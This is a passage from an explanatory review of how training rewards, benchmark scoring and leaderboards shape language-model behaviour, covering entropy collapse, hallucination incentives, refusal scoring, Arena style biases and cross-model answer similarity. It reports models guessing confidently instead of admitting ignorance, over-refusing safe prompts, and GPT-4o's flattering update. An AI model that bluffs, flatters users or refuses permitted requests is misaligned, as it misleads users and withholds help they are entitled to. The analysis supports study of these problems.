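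An early fall in entropy isn't necessarily harmful. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trained research agents to search over many turns, counts a fall as collapse only if it is sustained and the reward has stopped improving. In its runs, collapse happened later in training. Entropy can also rise first if the best strategies start out rare, because training must make them more common before it can make them dominant. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), entropy falls faster on prompts similar to the training problems than on others, and the model's confidence is less reliable when the collapse is more severe.

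The choice of algorithm also affects the timing. Tang and colleagues compared four algorithms and found that the three that raised reward fastest were also the most prone to collapse, in the same order. The fourth kept entropy high but did little to encourage the longer reasoning they wanted.

Low entropy doesn't fully explain the loss of solutions. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, and its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's. A model's entropy can also fall without any loss of methods if the model only standardises its wording.

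### Is the KL penalty at fault?

In *The Choice of Divergence*, presented at ICLR 2026, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) blame falling pass@k on the usual training objective. They argue that the standard reverse-KL penalty pushes a model towards one kind of solution, and that removing the penalty leaves nothing to stop the model from forgetting the others. They tested Llama and Qwen models on mathematics and on writing database queries. After training with the reverse-KL penalty or with none, models solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before. On tasks unlike the training data, models trained with the reverse-KL penalty did worse than those trained without a penalty.

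Other experiments gave conflicting results about the penalty. Yue and colleagues found that a small penalty left pass@1 about the same but greatly reduced pass@128, which fits the diagnosis. In Yang's experiment, making the penalty ten times weaker changed little. But when Tang and colleagues removed the penalty in tests on their smaller model, entropy collapsed and then reward crashed. The penalty had also helped control numerical instability in their training, so it may have been solving a different problem.

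Li, Zhou and colleagues got better results after switching the penalty from reverse to forward KL, but they also applied it only to problems that the original model solved reliably, and computed it on that model's stored correct answers. Continuing to train on these old solutions could preserve them whatever the direction of the KL divergence. The experiments are therefore good evidence that training makes models lose solutions, but weaker evidence that reverse KL is the main cause.

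### Proofs that nobody had found

Most of these experiments used small models and problems with known answers, while the strongest AI systems now solve problems that had no known solution. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. According to Scott Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs in November of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s.

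Trained systems can therefore find new solutions, not only repeat known ones. Yue and colleagues, however, claimed that a base model could reach the same solutions with enough attempts. The proofs don't settle this, because the systems that found them combined pre-training, post-training and an enormous search. With thousands of agents and a program that can check a proof, one success among many failures is enough, which is when a high pass@k is most valuable. Agents that build on one another's work can also reach results that no number of independent attempts would produce. Running the same search with the base model in place of the trained one would help separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the search.

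## How do scoring rules decide whether a model guesses, abstains or refuses?

A program that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one usually also gives 0 for "I don't know". A model then loses nothing by guessing, so "I don't know" can become a rare answer even if no rater ever objected to it. Some safety tests have the opposite effect because they give full marks for declining to answer.

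### Why guessing never loses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of scoring helps explain why models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods, after post-training. Suppose a test asks for the birthdays of 3,650 obscure people. A model that picks dates at random gets about ten right, while one that admits ignorance every time gets none. If the best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing has an expected score of p and abstaining has a score of 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero.

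When developers use the same rule as a reward, it directly affects the model's weights. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a question and gets one lucky right answer, five wrong answers and two that say "I don't know". The right answer has an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven responses have −0.38 each. Training therefore makes the lucky guess more likely and penalizes each "I don't know" exactly as much as each wrong answer.

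Kalai and colleagues put more weight on the indirect route, in which developers choose data, algorithms and model versions by their accuracy scores. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) illustrates this with two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The figures come from the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's report of that model's test results.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
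|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

### What common benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that appeared on prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the software test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions.

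The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. But its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair one with problems such as hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" could score below a partly false answer. LLM judges also sometimes accept long but wrong solutions to math problems, which adds another incentive to bluff.

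The sample of ten tests is small, and the argument fits some of them better than others. For example, a model seldom has a reason to abstain on IFEval's instruction-following tasks. Some other tests do reward uncertainty. Many questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, describe two people and ask which one committed a crime, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. But Kalai and colleagues surveyed general leaderboards, and BBQ was on a separate safety leaderboard.

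### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for errors. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" still earns 0, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a chosen confidence threshold. The expected score of an answer with probability p of being right is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score of a guess is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A guess with a 20% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3, or −2.2.

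| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 20% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long used penalties like these. Even a tiny penalty can change a ranking. In the SimpleQA comparison, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher than o4-mini once the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.04 points.

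Including the penalty in the training reward also makes abstentions more common rather than less common. If a wrong answer loses 3 points in the GRPO example, the right answer has an advantage of +1.68, each "I don't know" has +1.07 and each wrong answer has −0.76.

### Stating the cost in the question

Penalizing errors is an old idea. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) add that the penalty should be stated in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. They call this an open rubric and tested it on four frontier models with SimpleQA's 4,326 questions.

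They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it kept the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. The table shows the results when the question included no information about scoring.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score if errors cost 1 | Same, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
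| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy and raised every model's score under the penalty. A developer who watched only accuracy would have rejected it.

When told in the question that a wrong answer would lose as much credit as a right answer earned, the models did better even without the check. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. They still guessed too much at penalties of 3 and 9, where all four scored below zero and a model that always abstained would have beaten them.

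The paper reports that the check helped under an open rubric even when errors carried no penalty. But in that condition the models chose the better of two answers instead of abstaining, so the result doesn't show that abstaining can raise accuracy.

GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of the questions unanswered under the standard prompt, but only 1.5% when told to make its best guess. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. If its other answers stayed the same, only about one in eleven of the extra guesses was right, so most of its abstentions had been sensible.

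### Who chooses the threshold?

The right value of t depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A wrong guess at an acronym does little damage, while a wrong figure for a lift's capacity could lead to an injury. Kalai and colleagues concede that a penalty based on real harm would be impractical, because it would differ between tasks and users. They argue that an arbitrary threshold is still fair if the question includes it, and that a good model should adjust to any value.

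Stating penalties settles how to run a test, but not how a chatbot should behave by default. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely specify a threshold. The developer still has to decide how sure a model should be before it answers an ordinary question. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models say only that no answer is worse than a right one but better than a wrong one. The "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 subtracts one point per error, which amounts to setting the threshold at 50%.

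Three categories also leave out much of what a careful person would say. "Probably in the autumn" may be more useful than a date or "I don't know", but a grader that requires an exact date would mark it wrong.

### Can a few tests change the incentive?

OpenAI argues that adding a few hallucination tests is not enough while hundreds of other tests reward guessing. The weights in a combined index give a rough idea of how much one such test can affect a model's overall score. In June, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published the weights of its Intelligence Index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience, the firm's test of factual knowledge, counted for 8% of the index, and avoiding hallucinations on the same test counted for 4%. Humanity's Last Exam counted for 12%.

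The firm's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. Consider a model that gets half of the AA-Omniscience questions right and has a hallucination rate of 50%. If the index is a simple weighted average, answering one more percentage point of the questions, each with confidence p, changes the total by

0.08p − 0.04(2 − p) = 0.12p − 0.08

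The extra answers raise the score only if p is above two-thirds. But if the model also answers another 1% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam at the same confidence, it gains another 0.12p, and the threshold falls to one-third. One test with a modest weight can therefore discourage wild guesses, but tests that reward only accuracy weaken its effect considerably.

Better scoring would also leave one source of error in place. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will make mistakes even if its training text contains none, as long as its probabilities roughly match the frequencies in that text. For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the base model should get at least about 20% wrong. The reasoning resembles the coverage estimate that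 Wright and colleagues borrowed from ecology.

Studies that Kalai and colleagues cite found that post-training with RLHF and DPO reduced these errors, especially common misconceptions. The scoring argument is therefore about why some hallucinations persist, and the evidence for it is incomplete. The experiments show that accuracy scores penalise a method that reduces errors, but they don't compare models trained or selected under different scoring rules, so they can't show how much guessing the rules have caused.

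Removing errors may also narrow the range of outputs. The 2025 paper describes theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. At the extreme, a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors but has an effective number of responses of 1.

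### How often do current models guess?

Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience with a main score that adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Accuracy alone hides this difference, which is worth about ten points on the main score.

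The rates below come from two of the firm's articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

A strong model evidently doesn't have to guess on most questions it can't answer. All three companies compete on many of the same accuracy benchmarks, so those benchmarks alone don't determine the rate. Rates can also change quickly within one company. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Earlier in the year, Google's rate dropped by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to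 The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

None of this identifies the cause, because the models differ in their training data, rewards and settings, and any of these could affect how often they abstain. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Gemini 4 Carbon a rate of 4% at medium effort and the 11% at high effort. If both figures come from the same questions, raising the effort setting alone nearly triples the rate. The firm removed saturated questions from the test in October, so the rise from GPT-6 Astra's 51% in September to GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% in November does not show that OpenAI's models got worse.

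The rate also can't distinguish guesses from confident mistakes. A model that has learned a popular misconception may give a wrong answer with high internal confidence, and a penalty for guessing would not prevent that error.

A low hallucination rate also does not show that a model is reliable. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest main score on the revised test, 67, with an accuracy of 79%. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. That is about 57% of the 21% it did not get right, which is its hallucination rate. It made few errors overall because it answered most questions correctly. The small model LFM3-1.7B had a rate of only 8%, but a model can achieve that by declining most questions, including some it would have answered correctly.

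### When refusing never loses

A model that refuses may well be able to answer, unlike one that admits ignorance, but the scoring problem is similar. When raters compare responses to a dangerous request and mark the less harmful one, a refusal will usually beat a helpful answer, so the reward model learns to score refusals highly. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' jailbreak tests, for example, the reward model trained only on harmlessness comparisons rarely scored the harmful answer higher.

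A safety benchmark that contains only harmful requests gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. Developers who select versions by that score have no reason to prefer a model that can tell a dangerous question from one that only sounds dangerous.

Over-refusal tests penalize models for refusing safe prompts. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, has 250 safe prompts that are worded like dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. One of the safe prompts asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A model must distinguish the two groups to do well on both, because refusing everything fails all the safe prompts and always complying fails all the unsafe ones.

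Such prompts mostly have a clear right response once the reader understands them. Many real requests don't, because the same words can come from a worried car owner or a thief. Suppose a developer considers helping one thief nine times as bad as turning away one owner. Refusing is then better on average whenever more than 10% of the people who ask are thieves. If the share is 11%, a model that can only refuse or comply will refuse everyone, including the 89% with a legitimate reason.

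### Scoring the answer instead of the decision to refuse

OpenAI changed this choice in 2025 with a method it calls safe completions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward based on what the response contains, whereas earlier training focused on whether the request seemed harmful. The model first learns to reason about the written safety policy during supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards help, including indirect help such as a safer alternative.

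This example uses invented scores for a question about how thieves open locked cars to show the difference. It simplifies the new reward to helpfulness multiplied by safety.

| Response | Old reward, if the request counts as harmful | Helpfulness | Safety | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step method | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation and advice on prevention | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

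The general explanation scores no higher than the thief's instructions under the old rule, so training pushes the probability of both towards zero. The new rule gives the general explanation the highest score, so intermediate responses like it can become common again.

OpenAI reports that the method made models safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, made the remaining failures less severe and substantially increased helpfulness. The evidence includes controlled experiments and a comparison of GPT-5 with the older o3. The experiments are more informative about the method because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways.

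The developer still decides how severe each kind of content is, and a mistake in that scale would affect every response scored with it. A model could also learn one standard form of safe answer, such as a brief warning followed by general advice, which would make its refusals more useful but not much more varied.

Later work still has models refuse some requests. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that trains models to explain themselves and offer safer alternatives, partly because earlier refusal training proved shallow and brittle. Its own method keeps the boundary between what a model should refuse and what it should answer, but adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes so that refusals include an explanation and a constructive suggestion.

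## How do leaderboards and launch tests select a style of answer?

Developers can use a program to check whether a model gets a birthday right, but not whether it writes a good text cancelling dinner. To compare models on open-ended requests like this, they count votes from people or from language models standing in for people. If a developer then releases the winning version, millions of users who never voted get answers in its style.

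### From votes to a ranking

The best-known source of human votes is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena. Visitors choose between answers from two unnamed models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names right after the vote and counts only votes cast before the names appear.

The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn votes into scores. Developers use the same method to train reward models, but the site scores whole language models instead of single responses. The published scores are scaled like chess ratings, so a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of the votes, and a 10-point lead means 51.4%. Neighbouring models are often a few points apart, so a slight advantage in style can move a model several places.

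The ranking reflects the tastes of whoever votes, and the voters change. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A model that the site has retired keeps a score based on the earlier prompts.

### Correcting for length and formatting

In 2024 the research group that started the site, LMSYS, tried to separate style from substance. The method in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds a term for style, g · z, to the difference between the two models' scores:

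P(A beats B) = σ( s_A − s_B + g · z )

For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, then rescaled so that the weights of different features are comparable. Before rescaling, a gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. Headers, bold text and lists have their own terms. A regression estimates the weights g and the models' scores together, so if longer answers tend to win across the whole site, it attributes that advantage to length rather than to the models that write longer answers.

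Length had a weight of 0.249, far more than lists (0.031), headers (0.024) or bold text (0.019). If the rescaling is in standard deviations, a model whose answers are always one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival's would win 56% of the votes between them and, without the correction, score about 43 points higher.

The table shows how some models' ranks changed in August 2024.

| Model | Votes alone | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
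|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2 mini and GPT-4o mini had tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on votes alone, so style had hidden a considerable difference between those two models and Claude. But the correction may also remove points that a model earned. LMSYS acknowledges that a model may write more because it explains its reasoning, which makes the answer both longer and better, and the regression can't separate the two effects.

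The correction also removes only the average effect of length, so a model can still raise its score by writing long answers where voters particularly like them. It changes the scores but not the votes, so a reward model trained on the raw votes still learns the voters' full preference for length.

Voters also respond to tone. Chen, Chiang and colleagues (*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, 2025) had a language model label each answer's tone and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. In a regression that also included length and formatting, a very positive tone had a weight of 0.029, about an eighth of the weight for length, and the number of emoji had almost no effect. When they corrected the ranking for tone as well as style, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

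The style correction seems to have become the default for text. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site returned its new search leaderboard to the plain formula because style had different effects there. In May 2026, Arena added corrections for two biases in votes from a new format: voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when the earlier part of the conversation came from the same company's models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also corrects for loading time.

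### When a language model casts the votes

Human votes take time to collect, so developers also use automatic benchmarks during development. In AlpacaEval, an early and popular one, a language model compared a model's answers with those of a reference model. Its judges favoured long answers, and a later version, length-controlled AlpacaEval, corrected for this with a regression like the one on Arena. It measured length differently, however:

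z = tanh( length difference / standard deviation of length differences )

Because tanh levels off, the correction hardly grows once one answer is much longer than the other. A length difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.96 and three give 0.995. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) proposes a different solution, AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length.

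ArenaHard tests models on 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors, with a language model as the judge. Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 98.6% between ArenaHard's ranking of models and the human ranking. A developer can therefore select for the tastes of Arena's voters before any of them has seen the model. But a high correlation across models of very different ability doesn't mean that the judge and the voters agree about style. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, LLM judges strongly preferred agreeable answers when people had no clear preference.

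On some of Arena's newer leaderboards, the judge decides a narrower question. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on real tasks they carry out for users, using signals such as file downloads, retries and expressions of disapproval. Since October, a language model has judged whether a failed command was the agent's own mistake. This judgment depends less on taste than choosing the better of two answers does, but it only works for tasks with visible failures.

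### Publishing the best of several versions

Developers often finish training with several candidate versions of a model. If ten identical versions each collect 3,000 votes, chance alone will spread their scores with a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the best of the ten will on average score about 9 points too high.

Now suppose the versions are equally accurate and useful but differ in warmth and length, so their appeal to voters also varies, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The combined standard deviation is √(6² + 8²), or 10 points. The table shows the winning version's average lead over a typical one, assuming both kinds of variation follow a bell curve.

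| Versions tested | Lead when the developer chooses | Lead after many new votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 9.8 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 12.8 |

As new votes come in, the part of the lead that came from luck disappears, but the part that came from style remains because the new voters have the same tastes as the old ones. Collecting more votes before choosing would reduce the role of luck, but it would also make the developer better at picking the version with the most popular style, and the versions that a minority preferred would still never reach the public.

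### How much did private testing matter?

Singh and colleagues audited records of about two million comparisons and found that companies tested many versions privately and published only the scores they chose. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 unnamed versions on the main leaderboard and Google had 10. Several of the study's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the site.

Simulations in their paper give two different estimates of the advantage, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 from testing 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. The objection is sound, because for the best of 10 versions to gain 100 points, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, roughly ten times the voting noise in the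 example above.

LMArena estimates that the boost is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it falls to zero as new votes arrive. An 11-point boost is close to what chance alone would produce. LMArena adds that any larger gain must come from a substantially better model. But the leaderboard measures "better" by votes, so a version that wins more votes because it is warmer counts as an improvement.

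In a small experiment on the site, the researchers also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap, but a company could still publish the higher score. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is slightly more than twice its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference in appeal as well as luck.

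Private testing also supplies training data, because companies receive the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. To test the effect of this data, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on three mixtures of examples and compared its ArenaHard answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

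| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while performance on general knowledge fell slightly. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't show that the model would have done twice as well on the leaderboard. It's also unclear what the model learned. Arena's visitors ask many similar questions (7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January), so training on them could help even if the model learned nothing about the visitors' taste in style. The researchers didn't measure whether the fine-tuned models' answers became less varied.

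### The Llama 4 version that voters saw

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, but the version people could download was different. LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't expressly forbid testing customised versions, and that Meta had included "experimental" in the model's name.

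LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoji. The standard version later ranked 32nd. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so we can't attribute the drop to length and emoji alone, and Chen, Chiang and colleagues' regression suggests that the emoji won few votes. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

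The episode is the clearest case of a company tuning a model's style for a leaderboard. It is weaker evidence that leaderboards shape the models people use, because the model Meta released for download was not the one voters had preferred.

### What the rules allow in 2026

After the dispute, LMArena planned to mark a model's score as provisional if its developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. In September 2025, the site began marking the score of any publicly released model it had previously tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrived. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, keeps this rule, as does the version in force in October, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

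The October rules also address the problem with Llama 4. A company that wants a score before it releases a model must promise publicly to release the model within two weeks and confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it intends to release. If the released model differs from the tested one, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published, including those of private versions, and for a public limit on private testing, such as three versions at a time. The October rules require neither. Companies may still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw the versions they don't want. The "preliminary" label addresses luck in the voting, since it remains until new votes have diluted the old ones, but it doesn't address selection for style.

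Arena presents private testing as a benefit because visitors' votes help a company decide which version to release. A company can use those votes to find its most popular version, but whether that version is also the best depends on what voters can judge from a single exchange.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed a similar popularity test within the company. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, attributes the flattery to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's second account adds that the update combined the new reward from users' clicks with other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

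The trial with a small number of users could hardly have caught the problem. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. If people tend to click thumbs-up on flattery, a reward based on clicks makes the model flatter more. A trial that counts clicks has the same fault as the reward, so it treats the added flattery as an improvement.

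The expert testers were a more independent check. Some were concerned about changes in the model's tone and style, but they didn't identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI researchers were studying related questions, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. The company later called releasing the update "the wrong call".

The problem became clear only after two days of public use. On the Sunday night after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the flattery. It began withdrawing the update afterward.

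OpenAI then said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, even when user trials look good. For some releases, it planned an optional early testing phase. A sycophancy test should catch another update that flatters users this much. But like Arena's correction for length, it covers a trait that someone has already identified, and the next fault that users like may be a different one.

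In the first account, OpenAI also conceded that no single default could suit all of the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, a problem that better tests would not solve. It proposed letting people choose from several default personalities, which would reduce the need to pick one for everyone.

### What one answer per prompt leaves out

Arena's voters see one answer from each model. A model's expected share of the votes on a prompt against a given opponent is the average chance of winning across the answers it might give. The model therefore does best by always giving the answer most likely to win, as it does in training without a KL penalty.

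Suppose a warm apology to Sam wins 60% of votes against a rival's text and a joke wins 55%. A model that always apologises wins 60%, while one that alternates between the two wins 57.5%, which puts it about 18 points lower on Arena's scale. A company that chose by score would release the repetitive model, even though the joke was nearly as popular and some voters surely preferred it.

If the two texts were equally likely to win, both versions would score the same. Variety among equally popular answers therefore doesn't affect a model's ranking, and variety lowers the ranking only when some of the answers are less popular. Variety that follows the prompt can even raise it. Chen, Chiang and colleagues found that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them. A model that was always cheerful would lose those votes. But voters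 can't penalise a model for telling different people the same joke.

The same weakness affects any benchmark that averages scores over single answers, including ArenaHard and most tests of accuracy. Sampling more answers to each prompt doesn't help if their scores are only averaged, because the average doesn't show how similar the answers are. Tests such as NoveltyBench avoid this by comparing several answers to the same prompt.

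Arena's records could partly support such a comparison, since many visitors send identical prompts. Since July 2025, however, the site has limited how many votes on very common prompts count, so that these prompts don't dominate the ranking. Its changelog up to 26 October 2026 lists new leaderboards for expert questions, documents, video and agents. The Alignment Index, added that month, tracks unauthorised actions and false reports of finished work. None of the changelog's entries describes a score for how much a model's answers vary when different people ask it the same thing.

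## Do models from different companies give the same answers?

Switching from a repetitive chatbot to another company's helps only if the two models tend to give different answers. Suppose a model asked to write a text to Sam writes an apology 80% of the time and a joke 20% of the time. Two of its texts will be of the same kind 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A second model with these percentages reversed is just as repetitive, but a text from each model will match only 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If the second model has the same percentages as the first, the match rate stays at 68%, so switching doesn't help.

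### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang and colleagues measured how similar a model's answers are to each other and to other models' answers. According to the October 2026 revision of their paper, they tested more than 70 models and give detailed results for 25. Each model answered each of 100 open-ended requests from their Infinity-Chat dataset 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity among a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their descriptions of a phone case shared whole phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our".

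The team also pooled all 25 models' answers to each request and picked out the 50 that were most alike. On average, those 50 came from about eight models, so some of the closest matches were between different models.

The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. The 2025 version described two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. The revision more cautiously describes two prominent regions in a two-dimensional picture of the embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the metaphors in a related set of responses from 43 of the original study's open-weight models. A river appeared in 90% of them and weaving in 3%, so the models agreed on one answer more strongly than the two-cluster description suggests. But when Schaeffer and colleagues tried 12 topics on newer models, time was among the least varied, so this example exaggerates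 how much models usually agree.

### Counting exact matches

An average similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret because any two answers to the same request have a lot in common. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked models for a single word and counted exact matches instead of comparing embeddings. It put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models from more than 20 developers, eight times each.

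In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of all answers. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees, and "hammer" made up 95% of those about tools. When asked just to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Even when a model named a condiment other than ketchup, it said mustard 91% of the time.

People also have favourite answers, so Parikh compared the models with older surveys in which American students listed members of a category. Across 20 shared categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. Oak was the first choice of only 31% of students. When Parikh counted only each model's most frequent answer, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students.

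The comparison isn't exact, because the students knew they could name more examples and the models could give only one. Dropping the one-word limit made little difference for trees, where oak still made up 95% of the answers. It mattered more for painters, where "Picasso" was the most common one-word answer and Vincent van Gogh was the most common longer one. This is strong evidence that different companies' models tend to give the same answers when asked for an example from a simple category, but it doesn't show that they would write similar essays.

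### Similar content in different forms

For longer answers, Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models on 279 Infinity-Chat requests, with 30 answers per model to each. They removed instructions about style and formatting from the requests, then applied 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. For each measure, they calculated the average distance between answers from the same model, between answers from different models, and between random answers to any of the requests. They combined these into one number:

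N = (random − between models) / (random − within a model)

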